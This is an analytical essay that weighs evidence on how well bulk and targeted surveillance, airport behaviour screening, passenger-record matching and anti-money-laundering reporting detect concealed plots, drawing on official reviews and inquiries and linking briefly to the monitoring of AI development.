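The NSA still received more than 151 million phone records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. The 2018 records concerned more than 19 million different phone numbers, or about 1.7 million for each of the 11 targets that the court's orders covered that year.

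The programme cost about $100 million from 2015 to 2019 and led to 15 intelligence reports, or nearly $7 million each. According to a statement by two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, only two of the reports gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation. Bamzai and Nitze attributed the low yield partly to changes in technology since the original programme began.

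In 2018 the NSA discovered that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It deleted everything it had collected since 2015 and stopped using the programme in early 2019. The agency itself decided that the records weren't worth the trouble, which is unusually good evidence about their value because intelligence agencies rarely give up a legal power voluntarily.

### Section 702 and chosen targets

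Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a much better record. It lets the government compel American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it believes are abroad. Analysts choose the targets first, by phone number or email address, so it counts as targeted collection in the sense used here. But there were about 89,000 targets in 2013, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate for 2025 as 349,823. A court approves the general rules once a year but not the individual targets. The agencies also collect messages between targets and people inside the United States, and much of the political fight is over whether officials should need a warrant to search these messages for Americans.

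The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a second report in 2014, on Section 702, and judged that programme far more favourably than the collection of phone records. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, information from Section 702 first alerted the authorities to an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 it supported an existing investigation. Most of the plots were outside the United States. The emails that exposed Zazi also came from Section 702 collection. In 2023 the board again judged the programme highly valuable, though its members split over how far to restrict searches for information about Americans.

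Section 702 did better partly because the NSA reads the messages themselves, so it can learn what someone is planning as well as whom he knows. The NSA also often has no practical alternative, because an American warrant doesn't authorize a search of a suspect's house in Pakistan. And it starts with people whom some other source has already identified as worth watching, so the cases provide little evidence about plotters who never contact a known target.

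The search for Hajji Iman, a senior leader of Islamic State, is the best example of success against a determined concealer. The NSA and other agencies looked for him for more than two years before finding him in 2016, mainly through Section 702 collection on his close associates. He died in an American military operation that March. Officials say Section 702 also contributed to the 2022 strike that killed Ayman al-Zawahri, the leader of al-Qaeda, who had been in hiding for two decades. In both cases the agencies knew exactly whom they were looking for. The Iman search shows that careful people can be caught through less careful ones, but it took long enough that a secret AI training run could have finished many times over.

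Government officials usually defend the programme with a different statistic. They say that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary the president receives, relies on Section 702 information. This is good evidence that analysts use the programme heavily, but it doesn't show how much of the brief they could have written without it. The percentage would also rise if analysts cited the easiest source first.

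Encryption limits what Section 702 can collect. If only the sender and recipient can decrypt a message, the company that carries it has no readable copy to hand over. When Signal, an encrypted messaging service, received a grand jury subpoena in an unrelated criminal case in October 2026, it could provide only the date the user created the account and the last time it connected. Analysts would still get some leads from account details and connection records held by less protective services.

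The law expired on 12 June 2026 after attempts at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, as Tucker (2026) reported that day in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Collection has continued because the court approved a one-year certification in March, which lasts until 17 March 2027 according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group. In November the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law.

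*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes an attempt to renew domestic surveillance powers before the new Congress takes office. The senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees support renewal, while Sen. Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose it unless it includes major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to put the extension in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

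If collection had stopped in June, reviewers could have compared intelligence reporting before and after. Because it continued, the lapse provides no evidence of how much difference the programme made.

### Anderson's review of the British powers

Opponents of Britain's bulk powers relied heavily on the board's verdict on the phone records. Anderson accepted that verdict in his 2016 review but argued that it did not apply to Britain. The British power to acquire communications records covered different types of company and record. Analysts could use the data for purposes beyond counter-terrorism, and they searched it on a completely different scale from the NSA, which used about 300 seeds a year. Anderson also had 25 British case studies for this power alone, some of them about live attack plans.

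These differences are a good reason not to assume that the British power was useless. They don't show that it was useful, and for that Anderson relied on the case studies. His team also watched analysts at work on current operations. His conclusions on the four powers were:

- Bulk interception, in which GCHQ taps cables and then filters the traffic, had proved to be of "vital utility".
- Bulk acquisition, in which the agencies obtain records of who contacted whom from phone and internet companies, was "crucial in a variety of fields".
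- Bulk personal datasets, such as travel records, in which most people are of no interest to the agencies, were also of great use.
- Bulk equipment interference, or hacking large numbers of devices, had a distinct but unproven case. The agencies had never used it on this scale, so they could offer only hypothetical examples.

Anderson thought that the alternatives, where they existed, were often slower, more dangerous, less effective or more intrusive. But the agencies did not claim that the alternatives were always worse. GCHQ accepted that it could have obtained some of its results by asking companies for data on named targets, and MI6 did not claim that the datasets were essential to its work. MI5 told him that it was "difficult if not impossible to say precisely how much additional resource" the alternatives would have needed, so he reached no firm conclusion on their cost or delay.

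Anderson's verdict probably differs from the American one partly because his test was easier to pass. The American board looked at whether the programme had changed the outcome of an investigation, while a programme could pass Anderson's test by adding detail about known threats, even if it found no one determined to hide.

The 15 case studies on personal datasets give a rough idea of how many targets were hiding. Eleven concerned potential terrorists, two concerned hostile state actors, and two concerned people whom MI6 might recruit as agents, who were not necessarily hiding. The two state cases are the most relevant here because foreign intelligence officers are trained to avoid detection. They show that such data can sometimes be used to identify a skilled opponent, but not how often this fails.

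Liberty's main complaint was that Anderson had assessed whether the powers were useful, when the legal question was whether they were strictly necessary. Liberty noted that a minister had promised in writing that the review would address necessity, but that the word was missing from the terms of reference published the next day. It argued that almost any surveillance power is useful to somebody, including cameras on every street. It also worried that Anderson had already made up his mind, because he had written in 2015 that GCHQ's examples left him in no doubt about the value of bulk interception. Anderson said at the start of the review that he was "not too proud to change my mind".

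A more specific objection was that Anderson had not tested filtering at the cable as an alternative to bulk interception, which stores a large amount of traffic and searches it afterwards. Liberty wanted GCHQ to filter traffic as it passed through the cable, keep only the messages of known targets and discard the rest. Anderson did consider asking phone and internet companies to intercept particular people's communications, which GCHQ called impractical for some targets overseas. But Liberty said he never discussed filtering at the cable, although this was the focus of its submission.

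In 2023 Anderson reviewed the resulting law for the government. He recommended lighter rules for datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, and he supported letting the agencies look for new suspects by searching internet connection records, which show the online services a device has connected to. Parliament adopted both ideas in 2024. Liberty had opposed any collection of connection records, and Anderson had told Parliament in 2015 that Denmark had tried something very similar and repealed the law in 2014, partly because the police found the records less useful than they had hoped.

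### Can targeted collection replace it?

The 2015 National Research Council study of bulk signals collection examined the kind of substitute that Liberty proposed. Its committee concluded that no software technique could fully replace bulk collection when analysts need to look into the past of a newly discovered target. Filtering at the cable keeps a target's messages only from the day an analyst adds the target to the list.

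The committee saw ways to narrow the gap, though none of them recovers a conversation that nobody recorded. Agencies could add new targets to their filters faster, use records that companies already hold for their own purposes, and replace some limits on collection with automatic controls on how staff use the data.

The committee showed that bulk collection can do something that targeted collection can't, but it did not measure how often that ability changes the result of an investigation. The American board did examine this question for phone records, and it found no case among the 12 in which five years of stored history had produced a result that investigators couldn't have obtained otherwise. Phone companies keep many records anyway, so the NSA's copy added less than a copy of message content would have, since companies normally don't keep that content.

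Stored records would probably be more useful for monitoring AI than phone records have been for surveillance, and would probably intrude less on privacy. If inspectors found one secret data centre, old sales and shipping records could show where its chips came from and who else had bought from the same supplier. Because so few companies make the most advanced chips, the government would not need to store anything about the general public. A new law could require those companies to keep their records.

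### Germany's yearly counts

Agencies rarely publish how many messages their filters flag and how many turn out to matter, but in Germany a parliamentary oversight panel reports on this each year. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, can scan part of the country's international traffic for search terms connected with dangers such as terrorism, weapons proliferation and people smuggling.

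In 2010 the BND's search terms flagged about 37 million messages, of which the service found 213 useful, or about one in 175,000. Spam caused much of the total. After the BND improved its filters, flagged messages fell to about 2.9 million in 2011 and 850,000 in 2012, while it found 290 and 288 useful ones in those years. The service therefore cut its flags by about 98% in two years without finding fewer useful messages, and precision rose to about one in 3,000.

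The number of useful messages barely changed, and the published figures don't show why, because the panel counts only what the BND found. There may have been only a few hundred worth finding each year, or the staff may have had time to follow up only that many. The search terms may instead have caught the same sort of careless target each time and missed everyone who avoided the obvious words. A message could also count as useful without concerning a previously unknown person or leading to any action.

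## Attacks that were missed although information existed

After an agency collects a useful message, someone has to sort it from the rest, link it to what the agency already knows, rank it against other threats and act on it. The agency can lose a warning at any of these steps, and government inquiries after attacks are the best public record of where that happens.

An agency may miss a plot because it has no data about it, because nobody connects the pieces of data it has, or because its analysts interpret the data under a wrong assumption. Collecting more data is an obvious remedy only for the first problem.

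### No data

On 15 March 2019 Brenton Tarrant killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Royal Commission of Inquiry's report, *Ko tō tātou kāinga tēnei* (2020), found "no plausible way" that officials could have detected the plan "except by chance", as the American public broadcaster GPB reported. According to *Information Sheet 1* (2021), a summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the commission found that government agencies held only one piece of information that could or should have alerted them, an email that Tarrant sent to the Parliamentary Service just before the attack.

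Kolirin's *Mosque massacres could not have been stopped, report says* reports that Tarrant kept a low profile and told nobody what he intended. SBS's *The Christchurch commission's call to improve social cohesion* explains that the commissioners also blamed legal limits on counter-terrorism work and the agencies' small capacity. They criticised the agencies for an "inappropriate" concentration on Islamist terrorism, but did not think this was why the agencies missed him. Bulk collection of messages would probably not have revealed a plan he had shared with no one. It might have picked up racist remarks, but far more people make such remarks than plan a massacre.

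An agency can also lack data about someone it is already watching. Between March and June 2017, four attacks in London and Manchester killed 36 people besides the attackers. MI5 and the police reviewed their own work, and the government asked Anderson (2017) to assess those reviews in *Attacks in London and Manchester*. He had nine classified reports with 1,150 pages in total, and spent part of every week at MI5 and police headquarters. An inspector helped him check MI5's account against the original documents. He acknowledged that this was not the same as directing a fully independent review.

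MI5 already had files on three of the six men who carried out the attacks. Khuram Butt, one of the three London Bridge attackers, was under active investigation. Khalid Masood, who attacked Westminster, and Salman Abedi, who bombed a concert in Manchester, had closed files, meaning MI5 no longer considered them a threat. MI5 had about 3,000 active files and more than 20,000 closed ones, so a file was only weak evidence that someone would attack.

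MI5 began investigating Butt in mid-2015 after learning that he might want to carry out an attack in Britain. It suspended the investigation twice to free staff for more urgent cases, but had resumed it by 5 May 2017, and the investigation was still open when he attacked on 3 June. Almost two years of surveillance, at varying intensity, did not reveal the plot. Butt had become more careful after an arrest for fraud in October 2016, and Anderson reports that much about the planning was still unknown months after the attack.

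Masood seems to have acted alone, and his preparations looked ordinary. He bought two carving knives at a supermarket and hired a car. A system that flagged everyone who did both would mostly flag harmless people.

### Data that nobody connected

The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 received more than 2.5 million pages of documents and over 1,000 hours of audio recordings, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*. It also interviewed 1,200 people in ten countries, according to the Center for American Progress' *Bookmarked 9/11 Commission Report*. The commission found nine points at which a better organised government might have disrupted the plot, though it could not know whether any single step would have stopped it, The Washington Times (2004) reported.

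Well before the attacks, the CIA had linked two of the hijackers to al-Qaeda: Khalid al-Mihdhar, who phoned Yemen from San Diego, and Nawaf al-Hazmi. Fox News' *Fast facts missed opportunities* reproduces the commission's list of what went wrong next. Officials did not put the two men on a watch list until late August 2001, and did not take adequate steps in time to find them. They also failed to share information connecting Mihdhar to people involved in the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole. Mihdhar also had contacts with a long-time FBI informant.

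The British reviews found smaller failures of the same kind. Youssef Zaghba, another of the London Bridge attackers, told officials at Bologna airport in March 2016 that he was travelling as a "terrorist", then changed the word to "tourist". Italy put him on a European warning list, but under a serious-crime marker that did not identify him as a national security risk. British border staff recorded him passing through three times. Italy also asked MI5 what it knew about him, but the request went to the wrong mailbox, and MI5 has no record of replying.

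MI5 told Anderson it would have answered that it had nothing on Zaghba. But an officer who read the request would have learned that a man who wanted to go to Syria spent part of the year working in a London restaurant. MI5 had also received several reports about "Rashid", a Moroccan acquaintance of Butt's, but identified him as the third attacker, Rachid Redouane, only after the attack. It therefore held some information about all three men, but an analyst who put it together would have seen only that Butt had worrying acquaintances, not that the three men were about to attack.

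### Data read through a wrong assumption

In the months before the Manchester bombing, MI5 twice received intelligence about Abedi that turned out to be highly relevant. At the time, it thought the intelligence concerned either innocent activity or ordinary crime. In 2017, MI5 thought that an investigation would not have stopped him, while Anderson thought it conceivable that the attack might have been averted "had the cards fallen differently".

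A later public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, went further. It heard oral evidence and put its most sensitive findings in a secret chapter (5 Essex, *Manchester Arena Inquiry report finds a missed opportunity*, 2023). One MI5 officer admitted having considered the intelligence a possible national security concern (Hui, *MI5 director 'profoundly sorry' after review*, 2023). The law firm Hogan Lovells (2023) summarised the main faults as a delay in sharing the intelligence within MI5 and a lack of context when officers did share it. Saunders thought officers might have prevented the bombing if, four days earlier, they had followed Abedi to the car where he kept his explosives (The Irish Times, *MI5 'profoundly sorry' after report*, 2023). The head of MI5 called this a "slim chance".

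The two accounts probably differ partly because Anderson and Saunders had access to different evidence. Anderson checked MI5's account against its files, which recorded the agency's official assessment, while Saunders could hear officers explain what they had thought.

American aviation officials made a clearer mistake before September 11. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes a 1999 paper by the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office that listed a suicide hijacking among Osama bin Laden's options. The office judged this unlikely because it assumed that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The commission believed that if the center had done so, it would soon have noticed that the plotters needed a suicide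 attacker who could fly a large jet. Analysts could then have looked for people trying to learn to fly one.

The attack of 7 October 2023 is the most important of the four cases for judging how well surveillance works against a capable opponent. Hamas was a large organisation that knew Israel was watching it. Thousands of its fighters and other attackers crossed from Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had obtained versions of the battle plan in 2018 and 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), which summarises an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency.

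Most of the evidence about the attack comes from the agencies that failed. The Shin Bet and the army each investigated themselves, and the army has not published its full findings. A later army panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, according to Lappin's *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (2025). Israel still has no independent state commission on the attack. Its parliament voted 65 to 50 on 25 November 2026 to give preliminary approval to a bill that would create one, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

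The Israeli army assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", and Hamas used deception to reinforce that belief, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Officers therefore treated Hamas's attack plan, which they called "Jericho Wall", as a possible future scenario. In 2022 the army assumed that about 70 attackers could get in, but about 5,600 took part in the attack, Israel National News reported. Planners expected Hamas to cross at no more than eight points, but it had more than 60, according to DW.

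Before the October 7 attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior intelligence officers by email that Hamas had rehearsed the Jericho Wall plan and could carry it out. But Shlomi Binder, who headed the division that directs Israel's forces, never received a briefing on the plan while he held that post, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*.

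On the night before the Hamas invasion, the Shin Bet noticed that Hamas had gradually activated 45 SIM cards. Agents dismissed this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before and no attack had followed. At 3:03 a.m. the agency warned the other security branches of possible offensive activity, and a team went south, but it was far too small. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that some commanders and soldiers received no warning because intelligence officers feared that a visible reaction would reveal their methods to Hamas. A government that learned of a hidden data centre from a secret source would face the same choice between acting quickly and protecting the source.

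### What more collection could have fixed

More intercepts would have done little for Israel, because they would have reached officers who held the same assumption. Turgeman's panel concluded that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite". Officers could explain the preparations they saw in intercepts as an exercise or a distant ambition. A well-placed informant might have reported that Hamas had decided to attack, but the Shin Bet said that its network of spies in Gaza was poor after Hamas exposed an Israeli operation there in 2018.

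Extra data can make it harder for an agency to connect the data it already has. Richard Clarke, the White House counter-terrorism chief before September 11, told the commission that the number of terrorist warnings was "in the tens of thousands—probably hundreds of thousands". A warning about suicide hijackers would have been hard to spot among them.

Even the plots that agencies lacked data about are weak evidence for bulk collection. Tarrant told nobody about his plans, and Butt hid his from investigators who were already watching him. An informant close to Butt or more continuous surveillance might have uncovered his plans, but MI5 was running more than 500 operations in 2017 and could not give everyone that much attention.

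### Whether AI removes the analysis bottleneck

AI can read far more than human analysts can, and there were too few analysts before September 11. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had only 30 to 40, and they worked mostly on how to collect intelligence. The CIA created a branch for broader assessments in July 2001, and its chief started work on September 10.

Of the four cases, Abedi's provides the best evidence on automated analysis. MI5 used automated techniques to search the closed files of more than 20,000 people for those who might again be of interest, and he was one of a small number selected for another look. Officers had scheduled the meeting to discuss the names for 31 May, but he attacked on 22 May. Faster software would not have helped unless people had also acted on its results sooner. One success is not enough to establish a detection rate, and MI5 had not noticed that Masood,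 who also had a closed file, had become dangerous again.

Israel's experience suggests that agencies can expect too much of transcription software. Roni Numa, a retired general leading an investigation into the army's handling of Jericho Wall, was shocked to find that people in the units believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). He argued that the work needs someone who understands the culture as well as the words. His criticism is of what officers believed and includes no count of the intercepts the software got wrong. It may apply less to current language models, which handle context much better than transcription software.

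Language models could plausibly help connect data. A model could notice that an Italian request had gone to the wrong mailbox, or suggest that "Rashid" and Redouane were the same man. It is less clear that models would correct a wrong assumption. A model that learned from Hamas's past behaviour would have seen the previous year's SIM cards and might well have reached the same conclusion as the agents. A model also cannot analyse a plan that left no trace in the data.

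An agency could test these guesses about what the models would do. It could give a model its archives from the months before several attacks, mixed with archives from quiet months, and count the real and false plots the model reported. The model's training data would have to predate the attacks, because training on accounts of September 11 would lead it to look for flight students. A demonstration that a model summarises documents quickly would not show that it finds more plots.

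### The plots that were stopped

Inquiries usually follow failures, so they can make surveillance look worse than it is. Anderson asked MI5 and the police for a classified briefing on 20 Islamist plots that they had disrupted since October 2013. Most of the plotters had been under active investigation, and those investigations generally exposed them. Reviewing only the completed attacks might lead MI5 to conclude that people with closed files were the greater danger and move staff to the wrong group.

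The head of MI5 counted seven plots foiled and five carried out between March and October 2017. On those figures the authorities stopped 58% of the plots, though the count, like Kaplan's, leaves out plots that came to nothing on their own. By the end of the year, the authorities had foiled nine plots since the Westminster attack, according to the UK government's *Statement on reviews into the attacks in Manchester and London*. These successes are good evidence that targeted investigation works, but weaker evidence that it catches people determined to hide their plans.

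Hindsight also makes agencies look worse, because a signal seems obvious once everyone knows what followed. The 9/11 commissioners acknowledged this problem in their own work. One remedy is to check how often the same signal appeared when nothing happened, as the Shin Bet did with the SIM cards. That comparison makes the agents' mistake easier to understand, but it doesn't excuse Israel for neglecting a battle plan it had held for years.

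## Mass screening of travellers and payments

MI5 could choose whom to investigate, but an airport or a bank has to decide about every passenger or payment, nearly always without any earlier reason for suspicion. At both, a rule, a computer score or a trained observer flags a small share of cases, staff check them, and a smaller share goes to the police. The operators count what happens at each step, so screening produces more statistics than most intelligence work. But almost all of these statistics cover people who were flagged, and a determined concealer tries to avoid being flagged.

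### Watching passengers for signs of fear

In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints at US airports, began testing a programme to spot dangerous passengers by their behaviour. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes how it worked. Pairs of officers watched the queue for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave points for each one. They had learned 94 signs and spent less than 30 seconds on the average passenger. Anyone who scored above a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which together took 13 minutes on average. If a passenger then reached a higher score or turned out to have a fake document, the officers referred them to the police. By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 such officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

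An earlier GAO audit covered May 2004 to August 2008, when about 2 billion passengers boarded at airports with the programme. Observers picked out 151,943 of them and sent 14,104 on to the police, who arrested 1,083. The most common reasons were being in the country illegally (427 arrests), an outstanding warrant (209) and fake documents (166). TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of the arrests, and did not know whether the programme had ever caught a terrorist. Arrests were similarly rare in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, when about 61,000 referrals at 49 airports led to 365 arrests.

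The 2010 audit also looked for people whom the programme should have caught. GAO checked the travel of suspects in six terrorist plots that the authorities had uncovered. At least 16 of them had passed through airports with the programme, on at least 23 occasions. One flew from Newark to Pakistan for terrorist training in August 2008, a year before NSA intercepts exposed the plot against the New York subway.

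Suppose observers flagged none of those 23 trips. If the programme had a 20% detection rate, the chance of 23 misses would be about 0.6%, so a rate that high is very unlikely. At 10% the chance would be about 9%, which is low but possible. The trips are an imperfect test, because observers weren't always on duty and a man flying to a training camp may be less nervous than a man carrying a bomb. GAO suggested that the TSA study checkpoint video of such trips, which might have shown whether terrorists display the signs.

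Research on lying gives little reason to expect that screeners can identify attackers by their behaviour. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) covering more than 400 experiments over 60 years. People who judged others by their behaviour told lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the same 54% applied to liars and honest people alike, flagging a passenger would raise the odds that the passenger was lying by only about 17%. One of the meta-analyses found that police and other trained people did no better than untrained ones. Another found that liars tend to move their hands and feet less, although most people believe that they fidget more. Experiments with volunteers may understate how nervous a real attacker would be, but travellers who are late, afraid of flying or worried about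 their visas are nervous too.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, reported better results in its own study, published in 2011. The study compared 23,265 passengers whom observers had picked by their behaviour with 71,589 picked at random. Picking by behaviour was between 4 and 52 times as likely to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. The department counted passengers as high-risk if they had a fake document or a seriously prohibited item, or if the police arrested them.

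GAO obtained the data and found that the comparison was unfair. Passengers picked for their behaviour began the extra screening with enough points to have qualified for it, while those picked at random began with few or none. Both groups needed the same total to be referred to a police officer, and only the police could make an arrest. The first group would therefore have produced more arrests even if both had contained the same share of criminals. The observers also knew which passengers had been picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, they chose the "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind.

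I find the arrests the most telling part of the study. Everyone arrested from the random group had a fake document or an illegal or prohibited item. Most of those arrested from the behavioural group had neither, and the police held them for things like old warrants or being drunk. Even if the behavioural method did find more of these people, someone who is drunk in the queue is very unlike a person determined to hide something.

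Referral rates also varied widely between observers, from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. At least 76 observers took no part in any referral in two years. Of 25 observers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective.

GAO recommended that the TSA limit spending on the programme until it had scientific evidence that the method worked. The department refused, disputing GAO's statistics and its reading of the research. TSA officials also argued that the programme deters terrorists, which is hard to measure. It would be just as hard to measure if the programme deterred no one. Officials could point to 50 to 60 referrals that the Federal Air Marshal Service had passed to other agencies to check for terrorist links, but the TSA rarely heard how those investigations ended, so it could learn little from them.

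### Carrying weapons through the checkpoint

Ordinary airport checkpoints look for objects, which should be easier than looking for intentions. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), published by ABC News, reported that red teams posing as passengers at dozens of busy airports had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 out of 70 attempts. In one case described by Fortune (2015), a tester set off the metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

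The figure comes from officials who had been told the results. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports* reports that others confirmed it to CNN and that the official report was still being written. Officials would not say when the tests took place. Three detections in 70 attempts is a rate of about 4%, but the sample is so small that the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The result also covers only the methods the testers tried, and a checkpoint could miss nearly all of these and still catch an ordinary handgun in a bag.

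Even with those limits, the result is much more informative than the arrest figures for behaviour detection. It suggests that in 2015 a prepared person with a suitable hiding place would probably have got through. The failure in the pat-down matters most, because the metal detector had flagged the right man before the human check cleared him.

The Homeland Security inspector general, whose office ran the tests, partly blamed the nature of the work. In testimony published by his office, he described 50,000 officers doing tedious tasks that need constant vigilance, and called complacency a great danger. This fits the experiments in which searchers miss targets more often when they are rare, since a screener may go a whole career without encountering a real bomb.

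In 2015 the TSA found deficiencies in how it ran its own covert tests, according to a later GAO review. The inspector general's testers found problems with screeners' performance again in 2017.

### Passenger records in Europe

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send each booking to a police unit in the country of arrival or departure one or two days before the flight. The record can include the passenger's name, route, baggage, contact details and means of payment. Software compares it with police databases, such as lists of wanted people and stolen passports, and with patterns drawn from past cases. A pattern might pick out someone who buys a last-minute ticket in cash on a route drug traffickers often use. An officer reviews each match before passing it on.

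In 2019 the software matched 0.59% of passengers, and officers passed on 0.11%, according to a European Commission staff document (2020). The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. Out of every million passengers in 2019, the software matched 5,900, and officers cleared about 4,800 of them.

The EU's Court of Justice considered these figures in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) and said that at least five out of six matches in both years had proved wrong. That is correct for 2018, when officers rejected 84%, but slightly too high for 2019, when they rejected about 81%. The court upheld the directive but limited it to what is strictly necessary. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) explains that the judges accepted the many false matches because officers check every match. The court also banned machine-learning systems that change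 their own criteria without human review, which limits how far better AI could improve the matching.

Verfassungsblog criticises the judges for never saying how many false matches would be too many and never dealing with the base rate. The criticism is fair for the patterns, but less so for the databases. Checking travellers against a list of wanted people doesn't require guessing who is dangerous, and most of the errors are cases like two travellers sharing a name, which an officer can settle quickly.

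The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to questions from the Left Party, reports that airlines sent Germany data on about 177 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. Database searches produced 242,427 cases, while pattern matching produced only 4,615. After review, officers passed on 100,406 cases, or about 41%. This is a much higher rate than the EU's in 2019, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

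About three-quarters of the cases that were passed on concerned objects police were looking for, and the government had no data on the outcomes of those cases. In 12,819 other cases, officers met the passenger and confirmed that they were the person on the list. The alert was for arrest in 1,556 of these. In the rest, police wanted to locate, search or watch the person, or turn them away at the border.

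Police already wanted nearly all of these people, who flew anyway, presumably often under their own names. Arresting 1,500 of them a year is useful. But only the patterns could find criminals nobody was looking for, and they produced less than 2% of the cases. The German answer doesn't show how many of those cases led to anything. The number of pattern-based cases had fallen from 6,831 the year before, according to *BKA*, a heise online news report on the 2024 figures.

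The German law also doesn't apply to private flights, and the government told parliament that it had no information on whether traffickers or launderers use them.

### Reports on payments

Banks look for money laundering in a similar way. They check each new customer's identity, and their software compares payments with rules and with the customer's usual behaviour. Staff review the payments it flags. If staff still suspect a crime, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to a government financial intelligence unit. Police can then use these reports. Cloud computing companies would have a similar job if they checked their customers' identities.

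American banks and other firms file millions of these reports a year. Banks risk a large fine for failing to report a launderer but usually face no fine for reporting an innocent customer, so they have reason to report too much. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much laundering they detect. The share that police follow up is a better measure, but it is also ambiguous. A report that nobody reads this year may identify an accomplice in three years' time, and one that leads straight to an investigation may concern somebody the police already suspected.

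Another approach is to measure how much criminal money governments seize. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime and Europol, the EU's police agency, have each compared the amount seized with an estimate of what criminals earn. Both concluded that governments seize at most a few per cent of those earnings. The seizure figures come from official records, which countries keep unevenly. The earnings estimates are much less reliable, because they are pieced together from studies of markets, such as drug sales, in which nobody files accounts.

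If governments seized a hypothetical $5 billion, that would be 1% of criminal earnings of $500 billion, or 2% if criminals earned half as much. The percentage is very uncertain, but criminals keep nearly all the money either way.

Ronald Pol argues that anti-money-laundering rules barely affect criminals' finances and cost banks and their customers far more than governments recover. His comparison of costs with money recovered is hard to rebut, but it is less good as a measure of detection. A lot of criminal cash never passes through a bank, so no bank has a chance to flag it. The money recovered also includes cash that police seize in drug raids that no bank report prompted, which makes the screening look better than it is.

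In October 2025 US regulators told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file a report. This will save a good deal of work on harmless payments. It may also remove some of the best evidence about missed criminals, since an auditor could have sampled the dismissed alerts and checked how many of the customers later turned out to be criminals.

### What the records do for investigators

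Defenders of passenger records say that critics focus on the wrong use of them, and that much of their value comes after the police have a suspect and want to know whom he travelled with. In 2025 investigators in Germany and abroad sent the German passenger data unit 7,120 requests to search its stored records, and the unit found and supplied data for 4,580 of them.

The best case in the Commission's document concerns a man police had wanted for serious drug offences for more than ten years. They had a phone number they believed was his, and its records showed which countries it had been in and when. Only one otherwise unknown passenger had flown to and from those places on the right days. His booking gave police a new identity, an email address and a home address, and they arrested him. He was clearly a determined concealer, and it is hard to see how police could have made the match without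 records of everyone's flights, but they also needed the phone number to know which flights to look for.

In another case, police caught two men exchanging drugs for money. The men denied knowing each other, but the records showed they had flown together 20 times in two years. The patterns have also had successes. One flagged a previously unknown passenger because his booking resembled those of smugglers police had already arrested, and he was carrying 4 kg of heroin.

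National authorities chose these examples, so they show how the records can help but not how often they do. The Commission accepts that it is difficult to isolate the effect of the records in any one case. Some police forces also don't tell the passenger data units what became of the cases they receive, a problem the TSA also had. A new evaluation of the directive is under way, according to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* page, and it would be much more useful if it followed a sample of matches to their final outcomes.

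The same defence applies to payment reports. A second defence is that even a launderer who is never caught has to pay for front companies, false invoices and people willing to lend their names. If this costs him 10% of his income, the rules work like a 10% tax on crime, which would not appear in the figures for money seized. I think this is the strongest answer to Pol, but it needs evidence of what launderers charge and what they would charge without the rules.

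### Arrests and misses

The table compares the American observers with the German passenger records.

| Programme | Passengers | Flagged | Passed on | Arrests | Arrests per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US behaviour detection, May 2004 to August 2008 | about 2 billion | 151,943 | 14,104 | 1,083 | 7.1 |
| German passenger records, 2024 | 153.7 million | 214,240 | 89,982 | 1,525 | 7.1 |
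| German passenger records, 2025 | 176.9 million | 247,042 | 100,406 | 1,556 | 6.3 |

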